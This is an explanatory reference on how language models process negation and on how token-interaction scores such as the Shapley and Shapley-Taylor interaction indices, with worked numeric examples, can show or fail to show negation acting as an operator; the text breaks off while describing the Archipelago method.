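# Negation in language models: what token-interaction explanations reveal about grammar

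## Negation as an operation on meaning

Negation is the part of grammar that turns a statement into its denial. Every human language has it, and English mostly expresses it with small words such as "not", "no" and "never". These words are common. *SEM 2012 Shared Task* (Morante and Blanco, 2012) describes a competition on negation whose training text was *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, where 848 of the 3,644 sentences contain a negation. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words from the words around them, and the text it learns from also contains many negations.

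A program that sorts film reviews into praise and complaint should classify "this movie was not bad" as praise, though mild. The only word in the sentence that expresses strong feeling is "bad", and sentences containing a negation also tend to be complaints. To classify the sentence correctly for the right reason, the program must therefore use "not" to change what "bad" contributes. In "this movie was not good", "not" must have the opposite effect, making the sentence more negative.

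Negation changes the meaning of other words, which makes it a natural test for methods that explain a model's output by interactions between words. Two words interact to the extent that their joint effect on the output differs from the sum of their separate effects.

### Cue, scope and operator

A negation cue is the word or affix that expresses a negation. *Negation in Cognitive Reasoning* (2020) sorts cues into independent words ("never", "nor", "not"), affixes ("un-", "in-") and words whose meaning has a negative component ("deny"). Some cues consist of several words, such as "by no means" and "neither ... nor", whose parts are separated by other words.

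The scope is the part of the sentence whose meaning the cue affects. Morante and Blanco mark it with square brackets and leave the cue outside: "[John had] never [said as much before]". A scope can have gaps. In one of their sentences, a man reports hearing cries but "[is] un[able to state]" where they came from. The scope of "un-" also includes the subject, "He", but not the six words between "He" and "is". A scope can also be smaller than a clause. According to *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022), "not" governs only the quantifier in phrases like "not all" and "not many". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) gives two sentences that contain the same seven words. "With no job will I be happy" means that no job would make me happy, while "With no job I will be happy" means that I will be happy unemployed. A program that adds up word scores and ignores word order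 must give both sentences the same total.

An operator is an expression whose effect depends on the meaning it applies to, rather than being a fixed contribution. The simplest example is the negation sign in logic, which switches true to false and false to true, and can apply again to its own output.

Hermann, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2013), in *"Not not bad" is not "bad"*, worked out what this would mean for a system that represents words by lists of numbers. They gave each word $a$ a vector $\mathbf{v}_a$ for its content and a matrix $M_a$ for its effect on its neighbours, and combined two words by

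$$\mathbf{v}_{ab} = M_a\mathbf{v}_b + M_b\mathbf{v}_a .$$

They then split the content vector into a domain (colour, say) and a value (red). "Not red" should stay in the domain of colours and change only the value, so they required that negating any word leave its domain alone, flip its value and shrink it by a factor $\mu$ between 0 and 1. Call the matrix that does this $J_\mu$. The requirement is then

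$$M_{\text{not}}\mathbf{v}_a + M_a\mathbf{v}_{\text{not}} = J_\mu\mathbf{v}_a \quad \text{for every word } a,$$

and from this they deduced $M_{\text{not}} = J_\mu$ and $\mathbf{v}_{\text{not}} = 0$. "Not" has no content at all. It is pure function.

They also found a problem. Their simplified system combined the matrices by adding them, and they wanted "not red" to combine with other words just as "red" does. Together, these force $M_{\text{not}}$ to be zero, which contradicts the previous result. So a network can be designed with a slot for functions and still be unable to negate properly. The proof covers only that design, and today's models have a different one, but it is still useful to think of "not" as a word with a function and no content of its own.

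### Weaker than reversal

The factor $\mu$ accounts for "not bad" being weaker than "good". Suppose "bad" has a value of −0.8 and $\mu$ is 0.5. Then "not bad" has a value of +0.4 and "not not bad" has a value of −0.2, whereas in logic the two negations would cancel and return the value to −0.8.

Part of the reason is that "good" and "bad" are contraries, meaning that a film cannot be both but can be neither. Strictly, "not bad" rules out only the bad end of the scale and leaves open everything from so-so to superb. Habits of politeness narrow the meaning further, more for some adjectives than for others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "not happy" tends to convey "rather unhappy", whereas "not sad" usually means no more than it says. Double negatives also don't cancel out completely, so "not uncommon" is weaker than "common".

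In *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) asked people to pick the most positive and most negative of four terms at a time, and turned their choices into scores between −1 and 1. Putting a negator before a positive word lowered its score by 0.926 on average, and putting one before a negative word raised its score by 0.791. The ratings did not closely fit either of the two usual rules, which are to flip the sign of the word's score or to shift it a fixed distance towards the other side. The size of the change also depended on the negator, with "will not be" moving scores 0.41 further than "never" did.

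Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues (2024), in *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives*, measured how the interpretation of negated adjectives develops over time. Their 78 participants read phrases such as "not bad" word by word and moved a cursor to a point on a scale between two opposites. For negated phrases, the cursor first moved towards the adjective's own side, about half a second after the adjective appeared, then turned towards the opposite side from about 700 milliseconds. It ended nearer the middle than it did for the plain opposite, such as "good". A second group of 55, who got no feedback on their interpretations, showed the same pattern, which suggests that feedback after each trial had not taught the first group where to stop.

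Many words have no single opposite. A substance that is not a gas may be a solid or a liquid. "Not" here means something like "another member of the same family", and which member depends on the rest of the sentence. Any account of negation in a model has to allow for this, so it would be a mistake to count a model as failing merely because it treats "not bad" as less positive than "good".

### Three ways to get "not bad" right

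The simplest thing a model could do is treat "not" as a mildly negative word and add it in. Kiritchenko and Mohammad's ratings show why this cannot match human meaning. Of their 265 phrases with a negated positive word, 264 scored noticeably lower than the word alone, and all 71 phrases with a negated negative word scored noticeably higher. Whatever fixed number one picks for "not", it has the wrong sign for one group or the other. (Even the crude rule of shifting a score towards the other side is already an operator, since the direction of the shift depends on the word.)

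Adding up the sentiment of individual words can still work well in practice, because most reviews contain enough plain praise or complaint. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) note in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* that classifiers that ignore word order do well on long documents but fail on hard cases of negation in single sentences. Much later models can also mistake negation for negativity. In *Revisiting subword tokenization*, Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 whether words contained a negating affix, and about 8 percent of its 235 errors were on words with positive connotations, such as "fearless" and "indispensable".

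A model could also memorise a frequent phrase like "not bad" as a whole, as it must with "kick the bucket". Such a model would get "this movie was not bad" right and would also pass a test for whether "not" and "bad" act jointly. But it would fail on "not remotely amateurish", or on any other combination too rare to have been memorised.

The remaining possibility is a general operation that applies to whatever "not" governs. The network that Socher and colleagues built is one way to do this. For "not very good", it first combines the vectors for "very" and "good", then combines the result with the vector for "not", using the same function both times. The function includes a term that multiplies the two inputs together, so one input can directly alter what the other contributes. A model with a general operation should shift both positive and negative words in the right direction, handle words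 it has rarely or never seen under "not", and apply the change to everything within the scope of "not" and nothing outside it.

The accounts are compatible. A large network could store the common phrases, apply an operation to the rest and also have a general tendency towards the negative. So it makes more sense to ask which of these the network uses in a given sentence than which kind of model it is.

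### What is inside the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which first split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The splits are based on statistics rather than grammar, so they can break up a negative affix. Truong and colleagues found that BERT, an early Google model, splits "anticlinal" into "anti", "clin" and "al", while GPT-2 splits it into "antic", "l" and "inal". None of GPT-2's tokens corresponds to the negation cue "anti", so a method that scores each token cannot give the cue its own score. The best tokenizer they tested kept the negative affix intact only about three times in four.

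The model turns each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers that it learned in training, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention heads carry information between positions, for example from "not" to "bad". A feed-forward network, or MLP, then processes each position by itself. Both parts add their output to a running vector at that position, the residual stream. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, write the final state after $L$ layers as

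$$h_{L+1} = E + \sum_{i=1}^{L}\left(\mathcal{AO}_i + \mathcal{MO}_i\right),$$

where $E$ is the embedding, $\mathcal{AO}_i$ the attention output of layer $i$ and $\mathcal{MO}_i$ its MLP output.

The sum is over the model's components, not its words. An MLP's contribution at the position of "bad" depends on everything that has reached that position by then, possibly including "not", and that dependence can be nonlinear.

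The model uses its final state to compute a raw score, called a logit, for every token it could output. Exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives that token's probability. The difference between two logits is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities, and researchers often use it to measure how much more probable a model makes one answer than another.

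A masked language model, such as BERT, fills in a blank using the words on both sides. An autoregressive model, such as GPT-2 or Llama, predicts the next token using only the tokens before it. In "not bad", an autoregressive model cannot combine the two words at "not", because "bad" is not yet available, so it has to combine them at "bad" or later. Either kind of model can become a sentiment classifier if one replaces its output over the vocabulary with an output over "positive" and "negative" and trains it further on labelled reviews, which is called fine-tuning.

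### Four kinds of evidence

The most direct way to study how a model handles negation is to look at its outputs. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ only in the property under test, here the presence of a negation cue, and the test is whether the output changes as it should. Zhou and colleagues built 648 such pairs from 162 questions of the type "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ...". Outputs show whether a model responds to negation, and if the test words are unusual enough, they can make memorisation unlikely. But they reveal little about how the model produces its response, and they can mislead about its internal processing. The models in that study often answered a negated question wrongly even though "not" had shifted their preference in the right direction.

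One can also look for negation in the internal states, usually by training a simple classifier to tell from a vector in the middle of the network whether the sentence contained "not". In Llama-3.1-8B, Zhou and colleagues could do this almost perfectly by the fourth layer, using only the position of the negated phrase. Information about the negation has therefore reached that position early in the network. But the classifier could just as easily detect a copy of "not" stored alongside an unchanged "amphibian", and the result doesn't show that later layers use the information.

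Attributions and interaction scores measure how parts of the input affect the output. An attribution is a number for one token, which is hard to interpret for "not" because a pure operator contributes nothing apart from what it operates on. An interaction score is a number for two or more tokens jointly, so it suits the question better and can provide evidence against the additive account in a given sentence. It is harder to use the score to tell an operation from a stored phrase. Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024) found in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* that interaction scores rise inside idioms, as one would expect of expressions that a model has to learn whole. A high score for "not" and "bad" could therefore mean either that the model applies "not" to "bad" or that it has stored "not bad" as a phrase.

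An interaction score may look plausible to people without being faithful to what the model computes. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) tested for faithfulness by training models to perfection on artificial languages whose rules they had written. Some methods recovered the rules, but only under specific configurations.

The last option is to intervene by changing an internal state while the model runs and observing the effect on the output. When Zhou and colleagues stopped attention around layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B from bringing in information from elsewhere in the sentence, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply. Intervention is the only one of the four options that shows that the model's answer depends on a particular internal step. It is laborious, though, and the results are established only for the model and prompts tested.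 *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) uses the small version of GPT-2 because it is small enough to make such work practical, and leaves larger models for later. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) also combines output measurements with interventions on the negation signal.

Interaction scores are attractive because they take much less work to compute. Many of them need only the model's outputs on altered inputs, and they apply to any sentence. But they leave open two questions that are easily confused. Does "not" act as an operator inside the model? And if it does, can interaction scores show that it does, or would a model that had only learned many phrases produce the same scores?

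## What an interaction score measures

Interaction scores come from cooperative game theory, which studies how much each player adds to a team's earnings. When the theory is applied to a sentence, the tokens are the players. The value function $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the tokens in the set $S$ remain and a neutral baseline, such as a padding token, replaces the others. The output when every token is replaced is $v(\varnothing)$. The output must be a single number, such as a sentiment score that is positive for praise and negative for complaint.

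### Two tokens

For "not" and some other word $w$, the pairwise interaction is

$$I(\text{not},w)=v(\text{not},w)-v(\text{not})-v(w)+v(\varnothing).$$

The last term corrects for subtracting the model's starting point twice. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a sentiment classifier has $v(\varnothing)=0$, $v(\text{not})=-0.5$, $v(\text{bad})=-2$ and $v(\text{not bad})=+1$. Then

$$I=1-(-0.5)-(-2)+0=3.5.$$

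If the model only added up the effects of each word, "not bad" would score −2.5. It actually scores +1, and the interaction is the difference, 3.5.

The same 3.5 is the amount by which "not" changes the contribution of "bad". Alone, "bad" moves the output from 0 to −2, a contribution of −2. When "not" is present, "bad" moves the output from −0.5 to +1, a contribution of +1.5. Similarly, "not" contributes −0.5 alone and +3 next to "bad", which is also a difference of 3.5. The formula is symmetric, so a single score cannot identify which word is the operator.

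In game theory, two players have a positive interaction when they earn more together than separately, which gives them a reason to cooperate (Grabisch and Roubens, 1999, *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*). In sentiment classification, the sign depends on which end of the scale is called positive, so every interaction would change sign if the classifier measured complaint instead of praise. A large score can also come from an idiom, such as "green hand" for a novice, an example from *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020).

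Attributions to single tokens are harder to interpret when there is an interaction. The most common kind is the Shapley value. To compute it, add the tokens one at a time, record how much each changes the output when it arrives, and average over all possible orders. Two tokens have only two orders:

$$\phi(\text{not})=\tfrac12(-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-(-2))=1.25,$$
$$\phi(\text{bad})=\tfrac12(-2)+\tfrac12(1-(-0.5))=-0.25.$$

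The two values add up to the output of 1, as they should, but they make "not" look like a word of praise and "bad" look almost irrelevant, even though "bad" alone lowers the score by 2. This happens because each value is the token's separate effect plus half of the interaction, and that half, 1.75, offsets most of the effect of "bad". Jumelet and Zuidema note more generally that single-token attributions combine individual effects with interactions, so one cannot tell which of them produced a large contribution.

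Now let $v(\text{good})=2$ and $v(\text{not good})=-1$, with everything else as before. The interaction is $-1+0.5-2=-2.5$. It is now negative because the negated word is positive, and the Shapley value of "not" has fallen from +1.25 to −1.75, even though "not" itself is unchanged. An operator should behave this way, so averaging the interaction scores of "not" over a mixture of positive and negative words could give a number near zero even for a model that negates well.

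Some methods called interaction methods measure something else. Group ablation, one of the methods Jumelet and Zuidema compare, measures how much the output changes when both tokens are removed. For "not bad" the change is 1, and for a model that only adds the tokens' separate effects it would be −2.5. This is the total effect of the pair, so it can be large even when the tokens don't interact.

### Many words, one negator

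One score is not enough to work out what "not" does to the words it governs, but scores for many words can be. The following test is original to this reference. Suppose that across many words $w$, the output with "not" depends on the output without it in a straight line:

$$v(\text{not},w)=\lambda\,v(w)+c.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the factor by which "not" multiplies the word's own effect and $c$ is a constant shift. Putting this into the definition of $I$ gives

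$$I(\text{not},w)=(\lambda-1)\,v(w)+\big[c-v(\text{not})+v(\varnothing)\big].$$

The bracketed term is the same for every word, so plotting the interaction score against $v(w)$ gives a line with slope $\lambda-1$. For "bad" and "good" above, the slope is $(-2.5-3.5)/(2-(-2))=-1.5$, so $\lambda=-0.5$, which means that "not" reverses the sign of the word's effect and halves its size. Hermann and colleagues built this behaviour into their vectors with the factor $\mu$, which has the same effect when $\mu$ is 0.5.

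The table gives the main cases for $v(\text{good})=2$ and $v(\text{bad})=-2$, with $v(\varnothing)$, $v(\text{not})$ and $c$ all set to zero for simplicity.

| Slope | $\lambda$ | Output for "not good" | Output for "not bad" | $I$ for "good" | $I$ for "bad" | Effect of "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | only adds (here, nothing) |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | dampens |
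| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | +2 | cancels |
| −1.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 1 | −3 | +3 | reverses, more weakly |
| −2 | −1 | −2 | 2 | −4 | +4 | reverses fully |

From the second row down, the signs of $I$ are identical. A model that only dampens still classifies "not good" as praise and "not bad" as complaint, which is wrong both times, yet its interaction scores have the same signs as those of a model that gets both right. A negative interaction between "not" and "good" is therefore evidence against pure addition and nothing more. To claim that a model reverses meaning, one needs a slope below −1. (A slope above 0 would belong to an intensifier such as "very".)

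If the slope is 0 but the scores are non-zero, "not" adds the same amount to every word, but that amount differs from what it adds when it stands alone. This is still essentially the additive account, and a researcher who looked only for non-zero interactions would miss that.

Two words are also too few to distinguish multiplying from shifting. The outputs for "not good" and "not bad" in the running example would be the same if "not" moved every score 3 points towards the other side. A milder word separates the two rules. Let $v(\text{dull})=-1$. Multiplying by −0.5 puts "not dull" at 0.5, with an interaction of 2. Shifting by 3 puts it at 2, with an interaction of 3.5, the same as for "bad". Under the shift rule, the plot is flat for negative words and flat at a lower level for positive words, so a single line fitted through all of them slopes downwards. Fitting the two sides separately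 is safer. Kiritchenko and Mohammad found that human ratings don't closely follow either rule, so there is no reason to expect a tidy line from a model that imitates people well.

A more serious problem is that $I$ contains $-v(w)$, so an error in $v(w)$ appears on both axes. If the model responds erratically to a single word surrounded by padding, $v(w)$ hardly predicts $v(\text{not},w)$, and the fitted slope is near −1 whatever "not" does. Errors of this kind move every slope towards −1. They can make a purely additive model look as though it dampens, but they cannot easily produce a slope well below −1, so a finding of reversal is more trustworthy than a finding of dampening.

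Plotting $v(\text{not},w)$ against $v(w)$ gives $\lambda$ directly, but stating the test in terms of $I$ shows what a list of published scores would have to include. The scores must at least have signs. Singhvi and colleagues compute a vector of interactions, one for each possible output, and report its length relative to that of the original output vector. This is a sensible measure of how strongly two tokens interact, which is what they wanted, but a length is never negative. In the running example, taking absolute values leaves 3.5 for "bad" and 2.5 for "good", and the slope shrinks from −1.5 to −0.25.

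### Dividends

Real sentences have more than two tokens, and the others may affect how "not" and "bad" combine. Grabisch and Roubens argued that one should therefore look at a pair's interaction in the company of every possible set of other players. For tokens $i$ and $j$ and a context $T$ containing neither, that is

$$\Delta_{ij}v(T)=v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})+v(T).$$

With an empty context, this is the $I$ of the previous pages.

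The Harsanyi dividend extends the empty-context version to groups of any size. It is the part of the output that belongs to a set of tokens jointly, after subtracting everything that its smaller subsets already account for:

$$a(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T).$$

The bars mean the number of tokens in a set. For "not bad", the dividends are −0.5 for "not", −2 for "bad" and 3.5 for the pair. Adding the dividends of all the subsets of $S$ gives back $v(S)$ exactly, here $-0.5-2+3.5=1$, so the dividends contain the same information as the outputs. There are also as many dividends as outputs, so a sentence of 20 tokens has more than a million, including 190 for pairs.

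Dividends also describe how tokens interact when all other tokens are missing, which is an odd condition for language. Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, call this an internal interaction index and contrast it with an external one, which measures the interaction when all the others are present. Singhvi and colleagues use an external index that compares the full sentence with versions that lack one token, the other, or both. Most other indices average over contexts between these extremes.

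### The two Shapley indices

The Shapley interaction index, or SII, is the older of the two averages in common use. According to Fujimoto and colleagues, Guillermo Owen defined it for pairs, Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered it twenty years later, and Grabisch extended it to larger groups. For a pair in a sentence of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{SII}_{ij}=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\;\Delta_{ij}v(T),$$

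where $N$ is the set of all tokens. The weights have a simple origin. Glue $i$ and $j$ together into one unit, shuffle the units into a random order, and measure the interaction in the context of whatever comes before the glued pair. The SII is the average result. Each context size, from no other tokens to all of them, gets the same total weight.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, proposed the alternative known as the STII. It requires a choice of the largest group size to score, called the order. At order two,

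$$\text{STII}_{ij}=\frac{2}{n}\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\binom{n-1}{|T|}^{-1}\Delta_{ij}v(T),$$

while a single token simply gets its effect in an empty context, $v(i)-v(\varnothing)$. Here the pair stays unglued during the shuffle, and the context is whatever comes before both tokens. Since the earlier of two tokens tends to come early, small contexts count for more. With three tokens in total, the SII gives weights of 1/2 and 1/2 to the context without the third token and the context with it. The STII gives them 2/3 and 1/3.

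Both indices become easier to compare in terms of dividends. Imagine an output that is 1 when all the members of some group are present and 0 otherwise. Game theorists call this a unanimity game, and *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) describes it as a game that a single pure interaction completely determines. Any value function is a weighted sum of such games, and the weights are the dividends. So it is enough to know how an index shares out one pure interaction among the pairs inside the group:

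$$\text{SII}_{ij}=\sum_{T\ni i,j}\frac{a(T)}{|T|-1},\qquad \text{STII}_{ij}=\sum_{T\ni i,j}\frac{a(T)}{\binom{|T|}{2}}.$$

In both sums, $T$ includes the pair. A three-way interaction of size $c$ adds $c/2$ to each of its three pairs under the SII and $c/3$ under the STII, so the shares add up to $1.5c$ under the SII and $c$ under the STII. Dhamdhere and colleagues regard the SII's excess as inflation. It grows with the number of tokens, since the SII scores of all the pairs in a pure interaction among $n$ tokens add up to $n/2$ times the interaction's size.

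Game theorists usually justify an index by listing axioms, conditions that it ought to satisfy, and proving that only one formula satisfies them all. The SII and STII share three:

- Linearity: if one adds two outputs together, the scores add too. The interaction score for a difference between two logits is thus the difference between the two logits' scores.
- Dummy: a token that changes the output by the same amount in every context has no interaction with any other token.
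- Symmetry: scores depend only on what tokens do to the output, and not on their names or positions in a list.

These axioms leave many possible weightings. Grabisch and Roubens arrived at the SII by adding a recursive axiom and requiring each single player's score to be its Shapley value. Under the recursive axiom, the interaction of a pair $i$ and $j$ equals the value of $i$ when $j$ is always present minus its value when $j$ is always absent. This is a natural way to think of "bad" with and without "not".

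The SII lacks efficiency, the condition that all the scores up to the chosen order add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$. In "not bad", its single-token scores of 1.25 and −0.25 add up to the output of 1, so including the interaction of 3.5 brings the total to 4.5. The STII's scores of −0.5, −2 and 3.5 do add up to 1. Efficiency still doesn't single out one index for groups, as *SHAP-IQ* (2023) points out, so Dhamdhere and colleagues added the interaction distribution axiom. Under this axiom, a pure interaction among many tokens can't contribute to the scores of groups smaller than the chosen order. At order two, no part of a joint effect can appear in a single token's score, so the effects of larger groups must be divided among the pairs.

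Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, object to both extra axioms as less natural than the rest. In their example, a team of 11 people does a job that takes at least two. Each person adds 1 to the result and each pair subtracts 0.1 through friction, so one would expect pairwise scores of about −0.1. The STII gives +0.1. No one achieves anything alone, so all the single scores are zero and the 55 pairs share the whole result of 5.5. The SII gives pairwise scores of zero. Tsai and colleagues instead use a weighted least-squares fit to choose the scores whose sums best match the output on all subsets, and get −0.091.

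When only two tokens interact and the rest merely add, all three indices give that pair the same score, so the choice of index matters less than it may appear. The indices start to differ when three or more tokens interact, which negation can easily cause. The definitions also allow some freedom. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* shows that the STII would remain efficient if some token orders were more probable than others. For a language model, one could make orders close to reading order more probable.

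### Double negation

In a sentence like "It is not true that the film was not good", we can keep the surrounding words fixed and vary only whether the two negators and "good" are present. If a model negates exactly as logic does and outputs 2 when "good" appears without a negator, it outputs −2 with either negator alone and 2 with both. Without "good", it outputs 0 because there is nothing to negate.

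| Tokens kept | Output | Dividend |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | 2 | 2 |
| either negator alone | 0 | 0 |
| both negators | 0 | 0 |
| either negator and "good" | −2 | −4 |
| both negators and "good" | 2 | 8 |

The last dividend is the output of 2 minus the 2 for "good" and the −4 for each negator paired with "good", which gives $2-2+4+4=8$. It is large because the two separate reversals alone would lower the output to −6, but the actual output is 2.

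Now compute the pairwise score between one negator and "good". If the other negator is missing, their interaction is $-2-0-2+0=-4$. If it is present, the interaction is $2-0-(-2)+0=+4$, because this negator now turns a negative phrase positive. The SII weights the two contexts equally:

$$\text{SII}=\tfrac12(-4)+\tfrac12(4)=0,\qquad \text{STII}=\tfrac23(-4)+\tfrac13(4)=-\tfrac43.$$

The dividends give the same results, $-4+8/2$ and $-4+8/3$. So the SII between the negator and the word it negates is zero, even though the model negates perfectly.

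Dhamdhere and colleagues write that negation should appear as an interaction between the negation word and the sentiment word it modifies, and that if no such interaction is detectable, "the network needs fixing". The example shows that whether an interaction is detectable depends on the index. Dhamdhere and colleagues knew that the SII could miss interactions, because in their own example, a majority vote among three features, the SII of every pair is zero although no feature can produce a majority alone. Fujimoto and colleagues describe the SII of a pair as a weighted average of the pair's interactions in different contexts, so positive and negative interactions can cancel.

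The STII does better at first sight, since −4/3 is at least not zero. But consider a model that multiplies the effect of "good" by $\lambda$ for each negator, so that its outputs are 2, $2\lambda$ and $2\lambda^2$. The same calculation gives

$$\text{SII}=\lambda^2-1,\qquad \text{STII}=\tfrac23(\lambda-1)(\lambda+2).$$

The SII is the same for $\lambda$ and $-\lambda$. A perfect negator ($\lambda=-1$) and a model that ignores "not" ($\lambda=1$) both score 0, and a model that reverses and halves scores −0.75, the same as one that only halves. The STII also gives different behaviors the same score, since full reversal and canceling the word entirely ($\lambda=0$) both score −4/3. A negator scores exactly 0 on the SII only if reversal is complete, and human negation is weaker than that, as with "not uncommon". But the SII still doesn't distinguish dampening from reversing when negation is weaker.

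The other scores are no more helpful. The two negators have an SII of 4 and an STII of 8/3, so they are the strongest pair in the sentence under either index, even though they have no effect without "good". A diagram of the SII scores would connect the negators to each other and leave "good" on its own. All three tokens have a Shapley value of 2/3, so each "not" gets the same positive score as "good".

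Treating the phrase as a single unit doesn't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues define the benefit of a group as its contribution when its words act as one, minus what each word contributes without the others. Here the benefit is $2-2-0-0=0$, because the dividends of −4, −4 and 8 cancel. The pairwise index that Tsai and colleagues propose also gives 0 for a negator and "good". It is the best pairwise fit by their criterion, but its predictions are still off by 4/3 on every partial version of the sentence. For "good" alone, it predicts 2/3 instead of 2.

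All of these methods fail for the same reason. The effect of one negator on "good" depends on whether the other is present, but a pairwise score gives one number for both cases. That score can show that the tokens' effects don't simply add, and the slope test can show what a single negator does to many words, but neither can show that the operation works correctly on its own output, as an operator should. A third-order STII would be enough in this example, because its scores would be the dividends themselves, including the 8. Reporting the −4 and the +4 separately instead of averaging them would also be enough, and would usually take less computation. The same problem can occur with other expressions that reverse what follows, such as "nobody" and "I doubt that", because an SII average can cancel in the same way if the calculation removes the expression in half its contexts.

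## How interaction scores are computed

Computing an interaction score usually requires the model's output when some words are missing. A network has no standard way to process a missing word, so researchers must either replace it with something else or delete it and join the words around it. They must also choose a scale for measuring the output. Both choices can change the size of a score, and sometimes its sign.

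### Removing a word

The table shows five ways to remove a word from "The film was not bad". Here $f$ is the model, $x_S$ are the tokens that remain, and $x'$ are the replacements for the removed tokens.

| Method | $v(S)$ | Without "not" | Without "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | $f(x_S,\mathbf{0})$ | The film was ___ bad | The film was not ___ |
| Padding token | $f(x_S,\text{pad})$ | The film was (pad) bad | The film was not (pad) |
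| Interventional sampling | $\mathbb{E}_{x'}[f(x_S,x')]$ | The film was of bad | The film was not Tuesday |
| Observational sampling | $\mathbb{E}_{x'}[f(x_S,x')\mid x_S]$ | The film was really bad | The film was not good |
| Deletion | $f(x_S)$ | The film was bad | The film was not |

Using zero vectors or padding tokens takes little compute, since each $v(S)$ needs only one run of the model, but they aren't necessarily neutral. A transformer's attention usually skips padding during training, so a visible padding token in the middle of a sentence is unlike the training data. Jumelet and Zuidema warn that a model may behave erratically on such input. A score would then describe that behaviour and not how the model handles real sentences.

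Sampling replaces the missing words with real ones and averages the model's output over many draws. In interventional sampling, the replacements don't depend on the words that remain. Jumelet and Zuidema draw each one according to its frequency in a corpus, or take all the missing words from one real sentence. The results are often ungrammatical. In observational sampling, the replacements must fit the remaining words, which keeps the text fluent but requires a second model, such as BERT, to generate them.

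Observational sampling can also create interactions that the model doesn't have. Consider a model that ignores "not" and outputs −2 whenever "bad" is present and 0 otherwise. Suppose the sampler fills the gap with "bad" 10 percent of the time after "not", and 4 percent of the time when "not" is missing too. Then $v(\varnothing)=-0.08$, $v(\text{not})=-0.2$, and both $v(\text{bad})$ and $v(\text{not bad})$ are −2, so

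$$I=-2+0.2+2-0.08=0.12.$$

The score is positive, as it would be for a model that handles negation, but it comes entirely from the sampler. Interventional sampling would supply "bad" equally often in both cases, so the score would be zero. Jumelet and Zuidema report a causal argument for the same conclusion, that removing a word should break its link with the remaining words.

A related technique, expected explanations, computes the scores separately for many replacement sentences, then averages them. For the SII and STII, this gives the same result as interventional sampling from those sentences, because both indices are linear. For a method that squares its differences, the result depends on whether one averages before or after squaring.

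Deletion is the simplest option, but it treats the two words very differently. Without "not", the example is still an ordinary sentence. Without "bad" it is a fragment, which the model has rarely seen and which has no clear sentiment. If we keep "The film was" throughout, the interaction is

$$I=\big[v(\text{The film was not bad})-v(\text{The film was bad})\big]-\big[v(\text{The film was not})-v(\text{The film was})\big].$$

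The first bracket compares the two sentences of a minimal pair. The second compares two fragments, and the model's output on them could be almost anything, so a single score is only as reliable as the output on "The film was not". But the second bracket doesn't contain the adjective, so if we try many adjectives in the same sentence, an error in that bracket shifts every score by the same amount and leaves the slope unchanged. The slope test therefore works better when we keep the rest of the sentence than when we surround a single word with padding.

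### Logits and probabilities

Suppose a classifier's logit for praise starts at 0 and each of two words adds 2. Together they add 4, so they don't interact on the logit scale. As probabilities, the outputs are 0.5 with neither word, 0.881 with one and 0.982 with both, which gives

$$0.982-0.881-0.881+0.5=-0.28.$$

The same increase in the logit changes the probability less near 0 and 1, so the second word raises the output less than the first. If the logit had started at −4, the same two words would have an interaction of +0.28.

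Converting logits to probabilities can create interactions that look like negation. Suppose a model only adds up word scores, with −0.5 for "not", −2 for "bad" and 2 for "good". It has no interactions in logits, but in probabilities "not" and "bad" have an interaction of about 0.08, which is positive, as it would be if "not" reversed "bad". The interaction between "not" and "good" is also positive, at 0.06, whereas negation should make it negative, so testing both kinds of word would reveal the problem. Logits are the safer choice for a classifier because its last layer adds up contributions to them, but an interaction score always depends on the scale used.

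Models that write text don't output a single number to score, so researchers have to construct one. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) measures how probable the model's original answer remains when words are missing. For a true-or-false question, it uses the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False". The sign of this difference shows which answer the model favors, so a reversal caused by "not" is easy to interpret. The probability of the original answer shows only whether that answer depended on "not", and it would drop in the same way whether the answer was "True" or "False".

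### Removing pairs and groups

Group ablation measures the total effect of removing a pair. If $T$ is the rest of the sentence, that effect has three parts:

$$v(N)-v(T)=\big[v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T)\big]+\big[v(T\cup\{j\})-v(T)\big]+\Delta_{ij}v(T).$$

The first two are the tokens' separate effects, and only the last is an interaction. For all the pairs in a 20-token sentence, group ablation needs 191 runs of the model. Isolating the interactions by subtracting the separate effects needs only 20 more runs, each with one token missing.

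Archipelago works in two stages. It first computes the interaction of each pair twice, once with no other tokens present and once with all of them, then squares the two results and averages them:

$$D_{ij}=\tfrac12\Big[\big(\Delta_{ij}v(\varnothing)\big)^2+\big(\Delta_{ij}v(N\setminus\{i,j\})\big)^2\Big].$$

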